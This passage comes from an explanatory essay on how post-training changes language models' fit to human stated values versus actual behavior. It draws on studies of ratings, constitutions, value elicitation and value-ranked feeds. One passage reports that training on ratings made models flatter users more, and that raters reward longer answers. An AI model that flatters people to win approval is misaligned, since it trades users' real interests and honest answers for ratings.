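A model might have learned the human gap between stated values and behavior from text, which contains both people's ideals and accounts of what they did. Or post-training might have created a new gap by rewarding answers that sound good to raters. Comparing a base model with its post-trained version helps separate these explanations, because a gap learned from text should already appear in the base model.

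Binz and colleagues compared how well language models predict human behavior before and after post-training, using experiments with 208,021 participants. Post-training made models slightly worse at predicting people's responses, by an average of .11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and .14 for those trained to reason. In the Qwen family, the decline for models trained to follow instructions grew from .02 to .16 over four generations, even though the base models kept improving.

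These differences are small, and many of the tasks have little to do with values. In one, people decided whether "bunkpunk" is an English word. The study also shows that further training can improve predictions. After further training on human choices, Centaur predicted new tasks .28 standard deviations better than before.

In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) studied situations in which people often behave in ways that others would not approve of. They compared how well 120 base models and their post-trained versions predicted 10,050 human decisions in repeated games, such as bargaining over money or buying from a seller who may lie. They also tested many of the pairs on games played only once and on choices between lotteries. The table shows how often each version predicted better.

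| Human decisions | Base model better | Post-trained model better |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated games | 213 | 22 |
| Games played once | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The pattern changed even within a single game. In the first round of bargaining, the post-trained model was better in 61 comparisons and the base model in 32. From the second round on, the base model was better in 82 and the post-trained model in 4. By then, people could react to how the other player had treated them, for example by retaliating. Damage from post-training alone would not explain this pattern, because it should have made the models worse at all of these tasks.

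Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training moves a model toward behavior that people endorse and away from what people actually do. This fits their results for repeated games. But for games played once, they used the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone, as the measure of endorsed behavior. In a single prisoner's dilemma, that means betraying your partner, which few people rating a chatbot would reward as kind or fair. Post-training may therefore teach models both to act kindly and fairly and to follow textbook game theory, and the study can't separate the two effects.

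These two studies are good evidence that post-training changes how well models predict human behavior, but they don't explain why a model's own stated values differ from its choices. Huang and colleagues found similar mismatches in people and models. We would expect this if models had copied the human gap, but poorly matched options could also have produced the mismatches in both groups. None of the three studies of stated and revealed preferences was designed to compare models before and after post-training.

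The models probably did not copy their kidney decisions from ordinary people, since most people in the survey decided differently. They could have learned them from writing on medical ethics or from post-training. Hosseini and colleagues doubt that post-training explains everything, partly because the models also rated decisions based on past behavior as unfair. But post-training could have taught the models both the decisions and that view. Giving the same stories to base models would help settle this.

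Post-training can also move a model in opposite directions on the two questions. In the invented example below, people and models are first asked whether they would help a colleague move house, and then actually asked to help.

| | Say they would help | Help | Gap between words and acts | Distance from what people do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90% | 40% | 50 points | |
| Base model | 85% | 45% | 40 points | 5 points |
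| Post-trained model | 95% | 85% | 10 points | 45 points |

The post-trained model's actions match its statements most closely. But if the colleague invited 20 people and used this model's behavior to estimate how many would come to help, she would expect 17, and only eight would come.

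## What follows for aligning AI with values that people write down?

A model that almost always helps a colleague move house is a poor predictor of how many people would help, but people might still want an assistant that behaves that way. Developers deciding what an assistant should do learn about human values from several sources, each with its own typical error.

### Where human values enter an AI system

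| Source | What it contains | Error to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | Mostly statements, with some accounts of choices | The people who write most count most, and they write for an audience |
| Written principles | Statements | Broad words fit many different acts |
| People's comparisons of two answers | Choices with almost no consequences | People reward what pleases them at first sight |
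| Users' instructions | Statements, often about one task | People leave out what they can't put into words |
| Records of use | Choices with consequences | Habits, defaults and lapses look like goals |

Written principles affect a model through the training examples that developers make from them. Anthropic published the principles for its Claude models in *Claude's Constitution* (2026). According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude's 'Constitution' in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns*, Claude uses this document to write conversations in which the principles might matter, write responses that fit them, and rank possible responses. Anthropic can then train later models on this material, so the effect of each principle depends heavily on how the model that writes the examples interprets it.

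Comparisons have a different weakness, because people who rate an answer don't have to live with its consequences. In a 2023 project called PRISM, people said how important seven qualities of an AI's answers were to them, such as being factual or creative, and then rated several models' answers to the same prompt. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed 29,347 of these ratings from 1,396 people. Length, which the survey had never mentioned, was one of the strongest influences on the ratings. Answers one standard deviation longer than others to the same prompt scored 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale, other things being equal.

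People who gave a quality high priority did not clearly prefer answers that a program scored high on that quality. But the program's measures were crude, such as counting numbers and capitalized words to measure factual content. When Chen, Zheng and Zhu instead used other participants' opinions of each model, people did favor models that were strong on the qualities they had prioritized. Part of the apparent gap between people's stated priorities and their ratings came from how the researchers measured the qualities.

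More specific statements predicted ratings better, as the principle of correspondence would suggest. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings, but their ranking of the seven qualities did not help predict how much weight they gave it. But personal information barely improved predictions of which answer someone would rate higher. A formula that treated everyone alike was right 65.8% of the time. Adding what people had written in feedback on their other conversations, earlier and later, raised this by 0.13 percentage points, while a better formula that still treated everyone alike raised it by 1.11 points.

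### Training on ratings and steering with words

In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 PRISM participants returned two years later to test models trained on their own ratings. Each talked to four models without knowing which was which.

| Model | How often people chose its first answer | Rating after the conversation, compared with the generic model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on PRISM ratings and adapted to the person's own | 31.8% | +5.8 points |
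| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 points |
| Generic | 22.0% | |
| Given a written description of the person | 17.7% | −3.6 points |

Most of the benefit came from learning what people in general like. The written descriptions contained demographic facts and, for some participants, a summary of their wishes and past ratings. These descriptions seem to have made the results worse, but mainly because the models that used them gave shorter answers. After the researchers accounted for length, people's tendency to choose these models' answers less often was no longer statistically significant.

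Training on ratings also made the models flatter people more and act more like friends. People rewarded both behaviors, but a few minutes of conversation can't show whether either one is good for anyone over a year.

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared words and choices more directly. In the study, 267 American adults made 13 choices between lotteries and then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. They later made 13 similar choices themselves, which the agent tried to predict.

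| What the agent knew | Choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| The person's 13 earlier choices | 74% |
| A description that an AI wrote from those choices | 73% |

Two earlier choices, selected well, were as useful as the instructions. But the last row shows that words can carry nearly all the information in the choices. The participants found it hard to write the right words, and they were not reliably better than chance at picking which of the two agents would serve them better.

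This test favors choices because it counts an agent as right when it does what the person later does. That is reasonable for lotteries, where few people regret their taste for risk. Ellis and Huang point out that the right answer would be harder to define if people were impatient or wanted to look good.

Records of use can also go out of date. In an example from *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that operate phones, a user asks an agent to record "my usual morning workout". The agent finds many morning runs in the user's history and starts recording a run, but the user switched to cycling a month ago. Statements may last longer. Kirk and colleagues showed people their own descriptions of a good AI from two years earlier, and 92% agreed that the description still fit. But *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (2026) cites a study in which the preferences people stated at the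 start of a session often differed from what they then did.

### A user who values health and orders fast food

Suppose Ben writes in his assistant's settings that his health matters most to him. Over the next month he orders 20 dinners through the assistant, and 16 are fast food. The following evening he writes only "Order me dinner."

An assistant that had learned only from Ben's words would order something like grilled fish. Ben might be grateful, or he might cancel the order and use another app. The assistant would also have to guess what he means by health, which could be losing weight, eating less salt or getting enough food after training.

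An assistant that had learned only from his orders would get him a burger. If the next month is like the last, that is what he would have picked four times out of five. But his record may partly reflect the assistant's own suggestions. Suppose Ben accepts whatever it suggests on half of all evenings and chooses for himself on the rest, when he picks fast food 60% of the time. Then

share of fast food = .5 × share of suggestions that are fast food + .5 × .60

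Ben's fast-food share is 80% if the assistant always suggests fast food, the same as in his record, and 30% if it never does. The assistant could easily mistake the effect of its own suggestions for Ben's taste, much as an employer could mistake the effect of automatic enrollment for a wish to save.

Giving the assistant both a person's instructions and their past choices doesn't settle which it should follow when they conflict. Ellis and Huang found that when the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude Opus 4.5 followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49% of the time. What Ben gets for dinner would then depend on which company's model he uses.

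The assistant could instead ask him, preferably when he isn't hungry, whether he wants to change anything about his dinners. His answer could point to quite different problems.

| Ben's answer | What it suggests | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| "Nothing else arrives before nine." | An obstacle | Looks for healthy meals that arrive quickly |
| "I give in when I'm tired." | Weakness of will | Offers to take his order at lunchtime |
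| "I run every day, so I can eat what I like." | A different idea of what health requires | Keeps ordering burgers |
| "I wrote that in January." | A value he no longer puts first | Asks him to update his settings |

Suppose the assistant thinks Ben is equally likely to want healthy dinners or burgers. Whichever it orders, it should expect to be wrong on 10 of the next 20 evenings. If it first asks Ben which he wants, and his answer has an 80% chance of being right, the expected number falls to four. Asking once is worth it unless the question annoys Ben more than six wrong dinners would. Asking every evening probably isn't worth it, because the assistant would learn nothing new from most of the answers.

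People also say they find it more acceptable for an AI to ask about their preferences than to infer them. Kirk and colleagues had participants rate, on a 100-point scale, ways of adapting an AI to its user. Methods that rely on what people deliberately tell the system averaged 74, while methods that infer their preferences from sources such as chat history or psychological traits averaged 53. But *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) notes that explicit preferences are informative but scarce, so developers often infer preferences from behavior.

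Whatever Ben answers, he should still get a burger when he specifically asks for one, because that request is about this dinner and his settings are about his life in general.

### The case for and against written values

An assistant can ask Ben about his dinners, but a developer can't ask millions of users about every conflict before training a model. Developers need a description of good behavior to train the model toward, called an alignment target, and written values are one candidate.

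Supporters of using written values argue that people write down what they endorse, which may be better than what they do when tired or tempted. Written values can also apply to situations nobody has faced, where there are no choices to copy. Anthropic gives a similar reason for preferring good values and judgment to strict rules, which may not cover situations their writers didn't foresee. People can also read and debate written values. This is much harder with a million ratings, because nobody can tell which value made a rater prefer one answer to another.

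Critics reply that the words are often too vague to guide anything. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) gives examples from an earlier project that asked the public to propose and vote on principles for an AI. The winning statements included "The AI should always do the right thing" and "The AI should be fun." Supporters can answer that a capable model knows a lot about what people mean by "the right thing". Klingefjord and colleagues concede that this could work, but then nobody could tell from the principles which values the model follows.

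Lists of values also often leave out which value takes priority when two conflict. People who write these lists can add a ranking, but a ranking that is usually right may be wrong in a particular case. For example, a civil servant who puts fairness above loyalty might still save a drowning friend before a stranger.

People can also state a value without giving anything up. Milwaukee employers could tell an interviewer that they would hire a former prisoner without hiring anyone. But people who say how an AI should behave aren't promising to behave that way themselves. Judging values by what people give up would also count some people's values more than others', because a shopper who can't afford free-range eggs can still say that hens deserve better. Still, people who give nothing up can ask for privacy, safety and speed all at once, so asking them to choose between two of these would be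 more informative than asking how much they like each.

The last objection is that a few people choose the values for everyone. Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) reports that a team at Anthropic developed Claude's constitution with outside experts. Supporters can answer that the alternatives aren't obviously more democratic. Klingefjord and colleagues point out that the comparisons used in training usually come from a small group of paid raters, who are instructed by an even smaller group of employees. Records of use leave out everyone who doesn't use the product. A written document at least lets outsiders see what was decided, although it doesn't give them the power to change it.

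### Predicting people and deciding what to promote

The weak link between values and behavior matters more for some purposes than for others. Suppose 90 of 100 salespeople say that a seller should tell customers about a hidden defect. When telling would lose them a sale, 36 of these 90 tell the customer, and so do 4 of the other 10. The level gap is 50 percentage points, because 90% say sellers should tell and 40% do. The correlation between what they say and what they do is zero, because 40% of each group tells the customer.

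These answers don't help predict what the salespeople will do, but that is no reason for a company to build an AI salesperson that hides defects. Most of the 60 who kept quiet would presumably want to be told about a defect if they were the buyers.

A weak correlation between stated values and behavior is a strong reason not to use stated values to predict behavior, but a much weaker reason not to use them to decide what an AI should promote. Armstrong and Mindermann found that behavior alone can't separate a person's goals from their mistakes. For the same reason, no correlation with behavior could settle whether an AI should promote the values people state.

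Behavior still matters when an AI decides what to promote. If the salespeople never acted honestly and never minded, we would doubt that they endorse honesty, just as we would doubt Anna's concern for animals in the same situation. People may also find that they dislike a value once they have to live with it. And an assistant helping Ben eat better has to predict which healthy meals he will finish.

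### Eliciting values in a particular situation

Some researchers have tried to make written values less vague by tying them to concrete cases. Klingefjord and colleagues asked 500 Americans, representative in age, sex and political affiliation, how an AI should respond to one of three difficult messages. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do.

A chatbot then asked participants what they would pay attention to in such a situation. If someone answered with a slogan, it could ask about a time they had acted on the value behind it. The researchers count something as a value only if it matters to the person beyond the choice at hand. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend might want a place that is open and where they can talk closely. Only the second reflects a value, because the first matters only for getting dinner. The chatbot summarized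 each value on a card, which the participant could edit.

To rank the cards, the researchers had participants read short stories about people who moved from one value to another and say whether each person had become wiser. If most agreed, the researchers added a link from the first value to the second, marking the second as wiser in that context. The result was a "moral graph" of 85 values and 100 links. They ranked the values with PageRank, a method for ranking web pages in which each page passes support to the pages it links to. If people judge B wiser than A, and C wiser than B, the votes for B also raise C's score.

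The researchers found 60 conversations in which women said they had had or considered an abortion. As more people took part, the value these women expressed most often, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the PageRank ranking but fell slightly in a ranking by votes alone. This suggests that the method can pick up relevant experience without anyone choosing experts in advance, though this is only one value on one topic.

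About 89% of participants felt that the process represented them well, and as many thought their own value was placed fairly. But GPT-4 wrote the stories, and the researchers had instructed it to make each change seem like a plausible gain in wisdom, so some of the agreement may reflect persuasive writing.

Participants judged values from other people's scenarios suitable for their own scenario 38% of the time, the same rate as for values from that scenario. The researchers take this as evidence that the values apply to new situations, but it could also mean that the cards are still vague enough to fit almost anything.

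*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) builds on this work and warns that asking for values in plain text risks collecting blanket statements such as "pro-life". The interviews address that problem, but they still rely on people's own accounts of what they did. Nobody checked whether participants act on the values on their cards, and the 2024 study did not train a model on the graph.

### Feeds that people rank by their values

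Social media feeds offer a more practical test, because people can see at once how their stated values change the feed. In *Alexandria*, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) built a browser extension that reorders a person's X feed using any of 78 values from six published lists. A language model rates how strongly each post expresses each value the person has picked. The extension multiplies each rating by the weight the person gave that value, adds up the results for each post and puts the posts with the highest totals first.

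Suppose Anna gives caring a weight of 1 and wealth a weight of −0.5. A post about a neighbor's fundraiser that rates 2 for caring and 1 for wealth scores 2 × 1 + 1 × (−0.5) = 1.5. A post about a new sports car that rates 0 for caring and 2 for wealth scores −1, so it ranks lower.

In interviews, twelve people tried the extension with one of the six lists and then with the full library, and ten preferred the full library. In an experiment with 257 others, people with the full library of 78 values most often asked for more knowledge and informativeness, and many wanted less spam. People who had only the list containing equality gave it an average weight of .50, while people with the full library gave it .07. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that people with the full library had found more precise values, such as tolerance or compassion. These people may also have spread their attention more thinly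 over 78 options.

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* reranked X feeds using the 19 values in Schwartz's newer theory and tested whether people could recognize the change. In the first study, 141 people filled out a values questionnaire and then saw two versions of their own feed side by side, one with X's own ranking and one that put posts expressing one of their top values first. They correctly identified the value-based feed 76% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

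In the second study, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. They recognized their feeds 73% of the time if they had changed one slider and about 62% if they had changed more. Among the 47 people who could use all 19 sliders, the settings correlated .39 on average with their questionnaire answers. We shouldn't expect a perfect match, because someone who values security highly may not want to read about burglaries.

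The order of posts in the new feeds was almost unrelated to X's own order, with an average rank correlation of .06. The researchers conclude that current rankings don't reflect the values users want to see. But sorting the posts alphabetically would probably also give a correlation near zero, so the low correlation can't show that the new order is better. Milli's Twitter experiment is better evidence for the researchers' conclusion, at least for political tweets, because participants said which tweets they wanted.

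People can also recognize a feed without wanting to use it. The participants used their new feeds for only one session, and Ben's settings would probably look sensible for one session too. A stronger test would give people both feeds for several months, with a button to switch between them, and occasionally ask which one they were glad to have used.
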